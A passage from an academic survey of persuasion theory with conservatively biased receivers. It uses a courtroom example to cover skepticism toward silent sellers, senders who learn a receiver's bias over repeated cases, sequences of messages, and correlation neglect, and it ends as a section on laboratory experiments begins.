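At χ = 0.5, the worst third of sellers stay silent, and the buyer pays 1/3 for products worth 1/6 on average. At χ = 1, the worse half stay silent, and she pays twice what their products are worth on average. Too little skepticism harms her both by making her overpay for silent sellers' products and by giving more sellers a reason to stay silent.

### When silence has an innocent cause

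If every seller can disclose freely, no amount of skepticism is too much for a buyer, because only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. But she can be too skeptical when some sellers have no evidence to show. Kartik and colleagues follow earlier models in assuming that a sender without evidence can't prove he has none.

Suppose 75% of sellers have proof of their quality and the buyer loses the square of her error. Write s for the quality she infers from silence. Sellers with evidence of anything below s hide it. Her average loss is

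¼ × (1/3 − s + s² + s³)

| Quality she infers from silence | Share of sellers with evidence who hide it | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.083 |
| 1/6 | 17% | 0.050 |
| 1/3 | 33% | 0.037 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0.052 |

The correct inference is 1/3, the true average quality of silent sellers when everyone below 1/3 hides his evidence. This inference also gives her the lowest loss. Extra skepticism brings out more evidence, but only from sellers whose quality she was already judging almost correctly, and it makes her badly underrate the sellers who had nothing to show. So she can't gain by being more suspicious than the facts warrant, whereas the judge did gain by being harder to convince.

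A cost of disclosure changes this. Suppose all sellers have evidence but showing it costs 0.1. If the buyer infers quality s from silence, only sellers above s + 0.1 disclose. A rational buyer infers 0.1, and sellers below 0.2 stay silent. If she infers 0 instead, sellers between 0.1 and 0.2 also disclose, and her average loss falls from about 0.0007 to 0.0003. The rational buyer mistook silent sellers with quality near 0.2 for sellers of quality 0.1, and their disclosure corrects that mistake. Excessive skepticism therefore helps the buyer here, although 90% of sellers now pay to disclose instead of 80%.

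The buyer thus needs to know why sellers are silent. If they lack evidence, she should draw the correct inference from their silence, but if they are avoiding the cost of disclosure, an inference harsher than the correct one protects her. In practice, sellers may be silent for either reason or both.

### More sources, less disclosure

A buyer might hope to rely less on her skepticism by consulting several senders. Kartik and colleagues study senders who hold separate pieces of evidence and may have the same or opposite aims. If messages cost nothing, each sender discloses what he would disclose alone, so an extra sender can only help her.

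When disclosure is costly, a sender who is only just willing to stay silent accepts that the receiver will think worse of his case than the facts warrant, because silence saves him the cost. If another sender is likely to inform her, he expects her to move closer to the truth anyway, so he has even less reason to disclose. Kartik and colleagues prove that the receiver can lose more from this reduced disclosure than she gains from the new sender, even if the two senders have opposite aims. Better outside information can hurt her for the same reason.

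Concealing evidence can also be costly. In January 2015, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A sender will bear that cost only if silence makes the receiver think better of his case than she should. A second informed sender would probably correct her, so the first gains less from concealment. Each sender therefore discloses more because of the other, and the receiver always benefits from adding another sender.

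## Theory and simulation: a sender who learns the receiver's bias

In most cases so far, the sender knew how the receiver would respond and planned his messages accordingly. But a prosecutor meeting a judge for the first time may have no idea how conservative she is. Her accuracy then depends on how conservative he expects her to be and on whether he can learn more from her verdicts.

### Three prosecutors

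Suppose the judge has χ = 0.5 and could face any of three prosecutors. The first is naive and assumes that she is rational, so his incriminating finding makes guilt 50% likely. She puts the probability at only 40%, so she always acquits and is right 70% of the time, as she would be with no investigation.

The second sender is informed. He knows her χ, so he makes guilt 70% likely and wins convictions. By the earlier calculation, she gets about 87% of her verdicts right. The third sender is cautious. He thinks she is roughly rational but might make small errors, so he aims for 60% to be safe. This judge then puts the probability of guilt at only 45% and acquits, though any judge with χ up to 1/3 would convict.

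The table shows how often different judges are right with each prosecutor.

| Prosecutor | Guilt after his incriminating finding | Rational judge | Judge with χ = 0.2 | Judge with χ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cautious | 60% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Informed that χ = 0.5 | 70% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Within a row, a more biased judge never does better than a less biased one. The judge gains only by moving down a column, to a prosecutor who expects more resistance. A rational judge whom the prosecutor mistakes for one with χ = 0.5 does as well as a judge who really has χ = 0.5, while a conservative judge whom the prosecutor believes to be rational gains nothing.

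The same holds whenever the receiver has two actions and the sender always wants the one she wouldn't take by default. A naive sender supplies just enough evidence to make a rational receiver indifferent. A conservative receiver ignores that evidence and gets her default payoff, the same as a rational receiver gets. So with two actions, conservatism helps only if the sender anticipates it.

### How much caution costs the sender

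With his safety margin, the cautious prosecutor still wins 50 convictions per 100 defendants from a rational judge, only slightly fewer than the 60 he could win without it. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) uses the courtroom example to introduce a general result of this kind. Its receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best action's, and the sender doesn't know which she will take.

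The method mixes the sender's best policy for a rational receiver with some truth-telling. If the prosecutor reports the truth in a third of cases, chosen at random, and runs his original investigation in the rest, he incriminates 20 innocent defendants instead of 30. A defendant he incriminates is then 60% likely to be guilty. The judge's expected payoff is 0.6 from convicting and 0.4 from acquitting, so she convicts as long as she never makes a mistake that lowers her expected payoff by 0.2 or more.

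Chen and Lin prove that the sender's loss from such errors is at most

γ / (μ × Δ)

where μ is the prior probability of the least likely fact and Δ is the smallest loss the receiver could suffer by taking a wrong action when she knows the facts. The sender's payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The same expression limits what he can gain if her errors happen to favor him. For the judge, μ is 0.3 and Δ is 1, so γ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.33. The actual loss is much smaller, because a finding just above 55% is enough and still wins nearly 55 convictions. As before, a judge who still convicts gains a right verdict for every conviction he gives up.

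The result requires each fact to have a single best action, and each action to be the single best one for some fact. Chen and Lin give an example of what can happen when this condition fails. Two facts are equally likely, and the receiver has two actions. She gains 1 by taking the second action when the second fact holds, and gets 0 otherwise. The sender gains 1 only if she takes the first action when the first fact holds. If he reveals everything, she is indifferent between the actions when the first fact holds. If she then does what he wants, as is usually assumed, he gets 1/2 on average. But the second action is never worse for her, so she may always take it, which leaves him with 0.

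The bound is also uninformative when the judge is strongly conservative. A judge with χ = 0.5 acquits even when guilt is almost 70% likely, and she can lose up to 0.4 as a result. The bound is then above 1, which is more than the prosecutor could lose. In the courtroom example, it is informative only for χ below 3/7, or about 0.43. The "almost as well" claim therefore applies only to small errors, which also protect the judge only a little.

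### When the sender's knowledge hurts the receiver

With more than two actions, a receiver can gain from a naive sender, because evidence too weak to justify the action the sender wants may still justify another. For instance, in the earlier three-action example by Pan and colleagues, the receiver is deciding based on a fact with a 10% chance of being true. If she takes the cautious action, she gains 4 if the fact is true and loses 1 if it is false. If she takes the bold action, which the sender most wants, she gains 54 if it is true and loses 51 if it is false.

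With these payoffs, the comparison at χ = 2/3 and χ = 0.8 can be extended to other degrees of conservatism.

| χ | Her payoff with a naive sender | Her payoff with an informed sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 4.83 |
| 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| above 8/9 | 0 | 0 |

At χ = 0.5, an informed sender can still get the receiver to take the bold action, but only with evidence that makes the fact 90% likely. The receiver benefits greatly, as the judge did on a smaller scale. Her payoff peaks at 5.4 when χ = 5/9, because the sender then has to reveal everything. If she is any more conservative than that, the sender gives up on the bold action and her payoff drops to about 0.19.

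Between χ = 5/9 and χ = 3/4, she does better with the naive sender, whose evidence is stronger than she needs to take the cautious action. Above 3/4, that evidence no longer changes her action, so she stops benefiting from his ignorance. Whether she should want him to know her χ depends on which action he would then aim for.

### Detecting the bias from her choices

A naive prosecutor who expected 60 convictions and got none would soon suspect that he was wrong about the judge. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, work out how quickly someone can measure χ from a receiver's actions alone. Their observer only wants to know whether the receiver's χ is above or below some value τ, and doesn't care which action she takes.

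To test the judge, the observer uses the investigation that would be best for a prosecutor who believed χ = τ. After its incriminating finding, a judge with χ = τ would be indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the judge convicts, her χ is at most τ, and if she acquits, it is at least τ. The observer learns nothing about χ from the exonerating finding, because every judge acquits after it. Testing whether χ is above 0.5 therefore means waiting for an incriminating finding, which takes 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, cases on average.

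Each test can halve the range of possible values for χ. If the judge is open to persuasion, her χ is between 0 and 5/7, and seven tests narrow that range to a width of less than 0.01. This takes at most about 23 cases on average. Chen and colleagues prove that changing the investigation in response to earlier verdicts can't speed up a test of any single value of τ.

A single message is enough to test the receiver's bias if every message can be informative. The firm in the central bank example abandons its default small investment once it thinks a good economy is at least 75% or at most 25% likely. To test for χ = 0.2, an observer can send good news with a true posterior of 81% or bad news with one of 19%, each half the time. After either message, the firm changes its investment if its χ is below 0.2 and keeps the default if its χ is above 0.2.

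Some biases are impossible to measure. For example, no evidence can distinguish a judge with χ = 0.75 from one with χ = 1, because both always acquit. Chen and colleagues show that a test exists only if some message would bring a receiver with bias τ to the point of abandoning her default action.

They have benign uses in mind, such as giving less weight to the opinions of biased experts. But in the courtroom the test for χ = τ is also an attempt at persuasion, so a prosecutor can run it while trying to win convictions.

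### Learning while persuading

Pan and colleagues study a sender who learns the receiver's bias, χ, over T separate cases with the same receiver. They measure his performance by regret, the total payoff he loses compared with a sender who knew χ from the start.

Halving the range, as in the detection problem, is a wasteful way to learn, because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Against a judge with χ = 0.5, an informed prosecutor wins about 43 convictions per 100 cases. If he assumes χ = 0.53, his evidence is slightly stronger than necessary and he wins about 41.5. If he assumes 0.49, his evidence is slightly too weak and he wins none. Pan and colleagues compare him to a seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay, and who loses a little money if his price is slightly too low but loses the sale if it is slightly too high.

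The algorithm therefore starts with the most conservative judge the prosecutor could persuade, with χ = 5/7. He lowers his estimate in equal steps until she refuses to convict, so the true χ must lie between the last two values he tested. He then starts again from the top of that range, using the square of the previous step size, so the step size in successive rounds is 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. He repeats each investigation until it produces an incriminating finding, because he learns nothing from any other finding.

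Against a judge with χ = 0.5, the tests go as follows.

| χ he tests | Guilt after the incriminating finding | Her verdict after it | Her accuracy during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 55% | acquits | 70% |
| 0.46 | 67% | acquits | 70% |
| 0.65 | 87% | convicts | 96% |
| 0.59 | 79% | convicts | 92% |
| 0.53 | 72% | convicts | 88% |
| 0.46 again | 67% | acquits | 70% |
| 0.523 down to 0.503, in six tests | 72% down to 70% | convicts | 88% down to 87% |
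| 0.499 | just under 70% | acquits | 70% |

On average, the prosecutor won only about half a conviction fewer in total over the nine successful tests than an informed one would have, but about 3.7 fewer over the four refusals. This is why he takes many small steps in the safe direction and ends each round at the first refusal.

The prosecutor stops testing once the range is no wider than 1/T, and uses the cautious end of it from then on. With 256 cases ahead, he can stop after the last row, which he reaches after about 31 cases on average. Over the whole series, he loses fewer than 5 of the roughly 110 convictions that an informed prosecutor would win.

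### Why the cost of learning grows so slowly

In a round where the range has width L, the step is about L² or larger, so there are at most about 1/L successful tests. The sender loses at most an amount proportional to L on each, so the total loss from these tests doesn't grow as the range shrinks. The round ends with at most one refusal, which loses the sender at most one conviction on average. The regret is therefore roughly a constant times the number of rounds.

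Squaring shrinks the steps so fast that few rounds are needed. For T cases, the number is at most about 1 + log₂ log₂ T, rounded up. Squaring the number of cases adds only one round, so the limit is 4 for 256 cases, 5 for 65,536 and 6 for about 4.3 billion. With the halving method, the prosecutor may meet a refusal at any halving, so his regret can grow in proportion to log T, which doubles every time T is squared.

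Pan and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a slower rate for every possible χ. Suppose the sender has narrowed the threshold to some range. If he tests evidence from the weaker half, he runs a substantial risk of refusal, and if he keeps to the stronger half, he may give away a little too much in case after case. Either way, he can expect to lose at least a constant amount in each round.

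In simulations of both methods for a receiver with χ = 0.3, a prior of 25% and an action threshold of 60%, the regret matched the predicted rates. Since the simulated receiver satisfied the model's assumptions, the match supports the mathematics but is not evidence about how people behave.

The same rate holds with any finite number of actions and possible facts, but the sender first has to narrow the range of possible biases without regard to his payoff. In the three-action example, no single message secures the bold action from every receiver he might face, because some are too conservative. A sender who sent only safe messages from the start might therefore never try for it. Pan and colleagues begin with the detection test of Chen and colleagues and switch to cautious steps once the range is small.

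Under some regularity conditions, the rate also holds when the prior and both sides' payoffs change from case to case, as long as the sender can see the changes and χ stays the same. So a prosecutor could learn the judge's bias in fraud trials and exploit it in burglary trials.

### What the receiver gets from the learning

Pan and colleagues measure the sender's losses during learning, not the receiver's payoff, but the courtroom figures show how the receiver fares. Over the roughly 31 cases of testing, the judge with χ = 0.5 is right about 84% of the time. She is right more than 87% of the time while the prosecutor tests values of χ higher than her own, because he then gives her more evidence than she requires. When he gives her too little, she acquits everyone and her accuracy falls back to 70%. After the testing she is right about 87% of the time, and over all 256 cases she averages just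 under 87%.

So a prosecutor who learns the receiver's bias is almost as good for her as one who knew it all along, and much better than one who stays naive. In the three-action example, learning leads the sender to the informed policy, but whether this helps the receiver depends on χ. Her payoff is 0.30 with a permanently naive sender. With a sender who learns, it rises to nearly 4.83 if χ = 0.5 but falls to about 0.25 if χ = 2/3.

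Even then, the testing can't leave her worse off on average than she would be with no advice. The earlier guarantee for conservative receivers covers every signal, including those the sender sends only to learn about her.

### A sender who doesn't know the prior

The prosecutor needs to know the prior, the share of defendants who are guilty, to work out how likely guilt is given his finding. If he doesn't know the prior, the judge's refusal to convict could mean either that she is conservative or that fewer defendants are guilty than he thought.

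With two actions and two possible facts, Pan and colleagues show that he doesn't need to distinguish between these explanations. He can always incriminate the guilty and adjust only the share of innocent defendants he incriminates. He starts at zero and raises that share in cautious steps until the judge stops convicting. For χ = 0.5 and a prior of 30%, she stops at about 18%, while a rational judge would keep convicting up to 43%. He learns this limit without estimating χ or the prior, and his regret still grows only with log log T.

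In more complicated problems the two unknowns can't be combined so easily. The receiver's action depends on both χ and the prior probability of every fact, so a single choice no longer isolates any of them. Pan and colleagues show that in some of these problems regret must grow at least as fast as log T. They leave open whether any method achieves that rate.

In other papers, the receiver is rational and the sender lacks some other piece of information. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, consider a sender who has to learn the prior while persuading a receiver who looks only at the current case. His recommendations have to allow for his uncertainty about the prior, much as the cautious prosecutor's evidence allows for the judge's errors. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who doesn't know how the receiver's private information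 depends on the facts, and tries to learn this from repeated interactions. A persistent sender may therefore learn to work around a receiver's own sources of information as well as her bias.

### If the receiver changes or reacts

All the results on learning χ assume that it stays fixed. After his 31 cases, the prosecutor settles on evidence that is just enough to persuade a judge with χ = 0.503 and never tests again. If her χ later rose to 0.51, she would acquit everyone from then on, and both she and the prosecutor would be worse off.

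To measure the receiver's bias, the sender also has to know the receiver's payoffs. A rational judge with a stricter standard of proof can give the same verdicts as the judge with χ = 0.5, so someone trying to measure bias would mistake the strict judge for a conservative one. The difference doesn't matter to a prosecutor who only wants to persuade, since the same evidence persuades both judges. Chen and colleagues conjecture that detecting the bias becomes impossible if the receiver's prior and payoffs are private.

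The sender must also see what the receiver does. A seller who can't tell whether a customer bought elsewhere, or an adviser who never hears what his client decided, gets weaker evidence than these methods need. Pan and colleagues leave noisy and partial feedback as an open problem.

The most fragile assumption is that the receiver treats every case as if it were the last. Suppose a rational judge knows that the prosecutor is using the algorithm over 256 cases, and gives the verdicts that a judge with χ = 0.7 would give. During the testing she acquits after four incriminating findings that should have led her to convict, so she gets about two fewer verdicts right on average. The prosecutor then settles on evidence that makes guilt about 97% likely, and the judge gets 99% of the remaining verdicts right. If she had answered honestly, she would have got about 70% right, so the pretense gains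 her more than 60 right verdicts.

A rational judge can't hold out for better evidence in a single case without a binding promise, but she can over many cases, because an acquittal changes what the prosecutor shows her next. A prosecutor who suspected her of doing this would have reason to keep testing her, and the proof of the log log T rate doesn't cover the resulting contest.

A receiver who adjusts to the sender by a mechanical rule may do worse. Chen and Lin also consider one who doesn't know the sender's current policy and learns how to respond from past messages and payoffs. The sender can do almost as well against her as against a rational receiver who knows his policy, and in some cases much better. Their later paper, *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), points out that such a sender doesn't need to be able to commit to a policy. Announcing his current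 policy would make no difference, since the receiver chooses her response without seeing it.

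## Theory: a sender who spreads information over several messages

A prosecutor who learns the judge's bias over many cases still shows her only one finding about each defendant. He could also investigate the same defendant several times, deciding after each finding whether to continue.

Spreading information over several messages gains the prosecutor nothing against a rational judge. Bayes' rule gives her the same final belief whether she receives three findings one at a time or all together. The prosecutor could replace any series of tests with a single investigation that reports all the results at once, so he can still win at most 60 convictions per 100 defendants.

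A conservative judge is different because she and the prosecutor disagree after the first finding. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Yaron Azrieli and Rachana Das, studies how a sender can use that disagreement. Their receiver applies her rule again after every message, treating her latest belief as the new prior:

new belief = χ × previous belief + (1 − χ) × the belief Bayes' rule gives, starting from the previous belief

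She acts only when the sender has finished.

### Testing the innocent again

Suppose the judge has χ = 0.5 and the prosecutor begins with his best single investigation, which wins 42.9 convictions. It proves the other 57.1 defendants innocent. But the judge lowers her belief in their guilt only halfway from 30% to zero, so she still thinks each is 15% likely to be guilty.

The prosecutor can now give these people a second test, one that would flag every guilty person and a share ε of innocent ones. He knows that nobody left is guilty, but the judge doesn't. To convict, she needs 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5ν = 0.5, where ν is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after a flag, so ν must be 0.85. Starting from her belief of 15%, that means

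0.15/(0.15 + 0.85ε) = 0.85, which gives ε ≈ 0.031

The second test flags 3.1% of the 57.1 defendants, or about 1.8 people, and the judge convicts them. Convictions rise from 42.9 to 44.6, and her accuracy falls from 87.1% to 85.4%. A rational judge would ignore the second test, because she would already be certain that these defendants are innocent.

The prosecutor can keep retesting the people he fails to convict, but each time a test clears them, the judge's suspicion of them halves. The third test can flag only 0.7% of those who remain, and he never gets much beyond 45 convictions, however often he retests.

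### When a sender gains from several messages

Azrieli and Das show that a broad class of biased receivers share the judge's weakness. They assume that the receiver never completely rules out any possible fact, and that if message after message points to the same true posterior, her belief approaches it. Conservatism with any χ strictly between 0 and 1 meets both conditions.

The main result covers problems in which the receiver has two actions and the sender always wants the one she wouldn't take by default. Under the two conditions, the sender gains from a series of messages in every such problem if and only if the receiver's updating rule is "weakly Bayes plausible", meaning her prior is always some weighted average of the beliefs she could hold after an investigation. In the courtroom, this rules out an investigation that makes the judge more suspicious whatever the result.

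If the rule has this property, even the best single investigation sometimes leaves the receiver with her default action. She still hasn't ruled anything out, so further messages have some chance of changing her mind. If the rule lacks the property, there is some problem in which one message always gets the sender what he wants, as the empty advertisement did with the brand-loyal consumer, so he gains nothing by sending more.

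A series of messages can also raise the receiver's average belief, which no single message can do if she is conservative. In one of Azrieli and Das's examples, the sender's payoff is the receiver's belief that a claim is true, her prior is 50% and χ is 0.5. The sender proves to her whether the claim is true. If it is false, he stops, and she believes it with probability 25%. If it is true, he proves it again, which raises her belief to 87.5%. Her belief averages about 56% across the two cases, and this average approaches 62.5% if he keeps repeating the proof when the claim is true.

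### How much protection is left

The prosecutor can win more convictions by splitting his evidence into many weak tests. Suppose each test flags every guilty defendant and clears only a small share of the innocent ones. A flag slightly raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. A clearance proves innocence, but the judge only multiplies her belief by χ, and the prosecutor keeps testing. Many innocent defendants are cleared only after earlier flags have raised her belief, so she is easier to convince of guilt afterwards than in the two-test example.

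The limiting case, in which each test clears a tiny share of innocent people, gives these results:

| χ | Right verdicts per 100 after the best single message | Right verdicts per 100 after a long series of weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 80 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 100 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 95 |

At χ = 0.5 the series removes a little under half of the judge's gain from her bias. Running it would be laborious, because if each test cleared one in a hundred innocent people, raising her belief from 30% to 50% would take about 170 flags in a row.

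The prosecutor may have a better series than this one. Azrieli and Das say that finding the best series is difficult even in very simple problems, but they prove a limit on how many convictions any series can produce. When a defendant is innocent, a rational judge's belief in his guilt can't rise on average, whatever tests the prosecutor runs. A conservative judge's belief can't either, because it is a fixed mixture of her previous belief and the rational update. Her final belief that an innocent defendant is guilty therefore averages at most 30%. Since she needs 50% to convict, she can convict at most 60% of innocent defendants, or 42 of the 70. Adding the 30 guilty defendants gives at most 72 convictions.

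Using odds instead of probabilities gives a tighter limit. Among innocent defendants, the odds of guilt that Bayes' rule produces never rise on average. The odds of a mixture of two beliefs are never higher than the same mixture of their odds, so the conservative judge's odds can't rise on average either. They start at 3/7, and she convicts only when they reach 1. She therefore convicts at most 3/7 of the innocent defendants, or 30 out of 70.

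So the prosecutor can't win more than the 60 convictions he would win from a rational judge. His best series also convicts essentially all the guilty, since he can always finish by proving their guilt repeatedly. The judge's accuracy therefore stays at 70% or more. An unlimited series might remove all the protection her bias gives her, but against this prosecutor it can't make her worse off than a rational judge.

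A sender who wants to harm the judge can do more damage. Suppose his first finding puts all 30 guilty defendants in a group with slightly more innocent people than before, so that the judge narrowly acquits them all. He then gives the second test to the other 57 people, whom he has cleared. The judge convicts about 1.8 people, all innocent, and is right 68.2% of the time, compared with 70% if she had heard nothing.

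The guarantee that advice can't hurt a conservative receiver therefore holds for a single message but not for a series. It depends on her belief lying between her prior and the true posterior. For the innocent people whom the second test flags, the true posterior is zero, but her belief has risen from 30% to 50%.

### Repetition as a cure for stubbornness

At χ = 0.8, by contrast, a series of messages greatly improves the judge's accuracy. No single finding is enough for her to convict, because even proof of guilt raises her belief only to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44. A second proof raises it to 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 = 0.552, and she convicts.

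If the prosecutor can send only two messages, he has to make both nearly conclusive. He can get fewer than one innocent defendant convicted per 100 defendants, so the judge is right more than 99% of the time. With a long series of weak tests, her accuracy falls to 95%, still far above the 70% she gets from a single message. The sudden loss of protection above χ = 5/7 therefore depends on the prosecutor sending only one message.

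An honest adviser can use repetition too. The earlier judge with χ = 0.65 ignored an honest investigator whose test was right 90% of the time, because a positive result raised her belief in guilt only to 47%. A second positive result, from a test whose errors are independent of the first, raises it to 62%. If the investigator always runs two tests, she convicts only when both are positive, as a rational judge would, and her verdict is right 93.6% of the time.

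Azrieli and Das prove a general version for a sender and receiver who want the same thing. By repeating conclusive evidence, the sender can get them as close as he likes to the payoff they would have if the receiver knew the facts. He therefore gains from repetition whenever a single message can't achieve that payoff.

Repetition can help both sides even when their interests differ somewhat. Suppose the right budget for the department is 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely. The department head wants 0.1 more than the right budget and can prove which budget is right. With χ = 0.5, one proof leads the minister to choose 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, respectively. If the right budget is 1, he keeps repeating the proof and her choice approaches 1. If it is 0, a second proof lowers her choice from 0.25 to 0.125, close to the 0.1 he wants, and he stops. Her average loss falls from 0.042 to about 0.005, and his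 from 0.052 to about 0.007. Azrieli and Das prove that the sender gains from sending a series of messages in every problem with preferences of this form, for conservative receivers and many others.

### What the judge remembers

These results assume that the judge's latest belief replaces her original prior. Azrieli and Das discuss two alternatives.

The receiver might apply Bayes' rule to the whole series and become conservative only at the end, leaving weight χ on her original prior. The series then has the same effect as a single message, so the prosecutor gains nothing by splitting his evidence. Her conservatism still protects her as much as it does against a single message, but if χ is above 5/7, even conclusive evidence of guilt can't persuade her to convict.

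Or she might update from her latest belief but still pull every result back toward her original prior of 30%. Azrieli and Das suggest that this can make it harder for a sender to gain from a series of messages, and at χ = 0.8 it does. Her belief stays at 44% however often the prosecutor proves guilt, so she acquits.

At χ = 0.5, though, the same habit hurts the judge badly. Each time the prosecutor clears the defendant, her belief in guilt returns to 15%, however many times he has done so before. To get a conviction from there, he needs a flag that makes guilt 70% likely by Bayes' rule, so he can flag 7.6% of innocent people in every round. After five rounds of retesting, her verdicts are right less than 69% of the time. If he never stops, she eventually convicts everyone and is right only 30% of the time. The limit on the prosecutor's power disappears because her belief in an innocent person's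 guilt can now rise on average, from 15% back toward 30%.

Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which many people's next update depended on more than their latest belief. Whether conservatism protects someone against a persistent persuader may therefore depend on a detail of memory that doesn't matter when there is only one message.

### Updating rules that make timing irrelevant

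Some biased receivers are as immune as a rational one to a sender who splits information over several messages. Kobayashi (2026) identifies them in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* using divisibility, a property Cripps introduced in 2018. An updating rule is divisible if the receiver reaches the same belief whether they process several messages one by one or all at once.

Conservatism isn't divisible, so the order of messages can change the receiver's final belief. In an example from Azrieli and Das, a receiver with χ = 0.5 and a prior of 50% hears two contradictory reports, each right 75% of the time. Bayes' rule would leave her at 50%, but she ends up at 49% if the favorable report comes first and 51% if it comes last.

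Grether's formula, in which the believed odds are (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β, is divisible when α = 1. Two messages then multiply the prior odds by

(first ratio)^β × (second ratio)^β = (first ratio × second ratio)^β

which is also the effect of one message that combines them. So the prosecutor can't use further tests to wear down the protection that underreaction gives the judge with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Once he proves that someone is innocent, her odds of guilt are zero and no later finding can raise them.

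Kobayashi proves that if a rule is divisible, the sender does equally well with one message or several in every problem. If the rule isn't divisible, timing matters in at least one problem. The proof requires some regularity conditions and that a conclusive message lead to the same belief whatever the receiver thought before. Conservatism fails this last requirement, so Kobayashi proves a separate theorem for rules under which an empty message changes nothing. This theorem implies that for every χ strictly between 0 and 1, some sender who cares only about the receiver's action does better with two messages than with one.

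Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, reach a similar result by a different method, and theirs also covers senders whose payoffs depend directly on beliefs. They show that a series of messages never helps any sender if and only if the rule is divisible. They describe a divisible rule as essentially Bayesian, because the receiver in effect converts her prior to another scale, applies Bayes' rule there, and converts the answer back. For example, the judge with α = 1 and β = 0.5 squares her prior odds, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, and takes the square root.

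More information can still hurt a receiver whose rule is immune to timing. Yang and Yang point out that Whitmeyer's theorem applies to every divisible rule except Bayes' rule.

### Base-rate neglect and empty messages

Timing matters if the judge neglects base rates (α < 1). Each time she updates, she moves her prior odds toward 50-50, even if the message tells her nothing. With α = 0.5, an empty message raises her belief in guilt from 30% to about 40%. Kobayashi shows that in the courtroom example, a prosecutor facing such a judge does better with two messages than with one, whatever the value of β. His best plan is to send an empty message first and investigate afterward.

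Suppose the judge has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so she neglects the base rate but also strongly underreacts to evidence. With a single message, the underreaction dominates, and she is right 87% of the time. The table shows what happens when the prosecutor sends empty reports before his investigation.

| Empty reports first | Convictions per 100 defendants | Right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 87 |
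| 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 76 | 54 |
| 3 | 87 | 43 |

After enough empty reports, the judge convicts nearly everyone. Kobayashi regards such extreme outcomes as unnatural in some settings, and suggests that modelers may need to limit the number of messages or use a different rule. It is hard to believe that a real judge would come to think guilt 50% likely just because the prosecutor kept filing empty reports. But the example shows that analyzing the case of a single message may not be enough to tell whether a receiver is well protected.

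If α is 1 or more, the prosecutor gains nothing from a second message in this example. When α is above 1, an empty report moves the judge further from convicting, so the prosecutor presents his best investigation first.

### Reports that are not independent

The second test helped the honest investigator because its errors were independent of the first test's errors. A receiver who assumes that all reports are independent is open to much more powerful manipulation. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who interprets any single report correctly but doesn't realize that the sender may have coordinated several of them. They mention coordinated networks of fake social media accounts as a real example.

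A prosecutor can win more convictions by running one test and having several experts report the result, if the judge counts each report as new evidence. If she is otherwise rational, she needs a combined likelihood ratio of 7/3 to convict, so with two reports each needs a ratio of only √(7/3), about 1.53. The prosecutor can then incriminate 46 innocent people instead of the 30 he could with one report, and the judge is right 54% of the time. With ten reports, she is right only 36% of the time.

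Sending copies of one report has limits when the sender wants the receiver to make different mistakes in different circumstances. Levy and colleagues consider an "evil" sender who wants the receiver to be at least two-thirds sure of whichever of two equally likely claims is false. With one report, the sender can succeed at most a third of the time. With any number of copies, he succeeds less than half the time, because a report that favors a claim must be more common when that claim is true.

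Three reports are enough for the sender to reach one half if he sometimes makes them disagree. Half the time he makes all three correct, and otherwise he makes exactly one correct. Each report is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, as the receiver expects. When two reports are wrong, she treats the three as independent evidence and becomes two-thirds sure of the wrong fact. If she understood the arrangement, she would know that whenever the reports disagree, the one in the minority is right, and she would never be fooled.

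With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, the sender can fool her two-thirds of the time. Levy and colleagues prove that as the number of reports grows, the probability that he can make her hold almost exactly the belief he chooses in each circumstance approaches 1. They present this as a worst case, since their receiver suspects no correlation between the reports and the sender can commit to an elaborate scheme with as many reports as he likes. In Azrieli and Das's model, by contrast, the receiver's conservatism limits the sender's power however many messages he sends.

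The same person may well have both biases. Suppose the judge with χ = 0.5 treats all the reports as independent, combines them, and then moves halfway from her prior to the belief they seem to justify. She convicts only if the combined likelihood ratio is at least 49/9, or about 5.4. If the prosecutor sends one report, it must supply that whole ratio, and 87% of her verdicts are right. If he sends two copies of one report, each needs a ratio of only 7/3, the same as for a rational judge with one report. He then wins 60 convictions and her accuracy falls to 70%, so the second copy removes all the protection of her conservatism. A third copy lowers her accuracy to 60%, which is worse than if she had heard no reports.

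## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to a persuader

The judges and consumers in these models follow a formula, and most of the senders respond to it perfectly. Experiments can show whether real people make the same mistakes and whether those mistakes raise their earnings.

To test whether people's mistakes protect them, an experiment needs some senders who gain experience with people and others who gain experience with a computer that applies Bayes' rule. The mistakes are protective if people earn more when facing the first group than the computer earns when facing the second. Having people and the computer face the same sender isn't enough, because any protection comes from a change in what the sender reveals. None of the experiments described here makes the required comparison, so none isolates the protective effect, though several measure part of it.

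### How people respond to commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego ran a laboratory version of the courtroom game in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022). Most of the figures below come from their 2019 working paper of the same name. The 384 subjects were undergraduates at New York University. Each played 25 paid rounds, always as sender or always as receiver, with a random partner each round.

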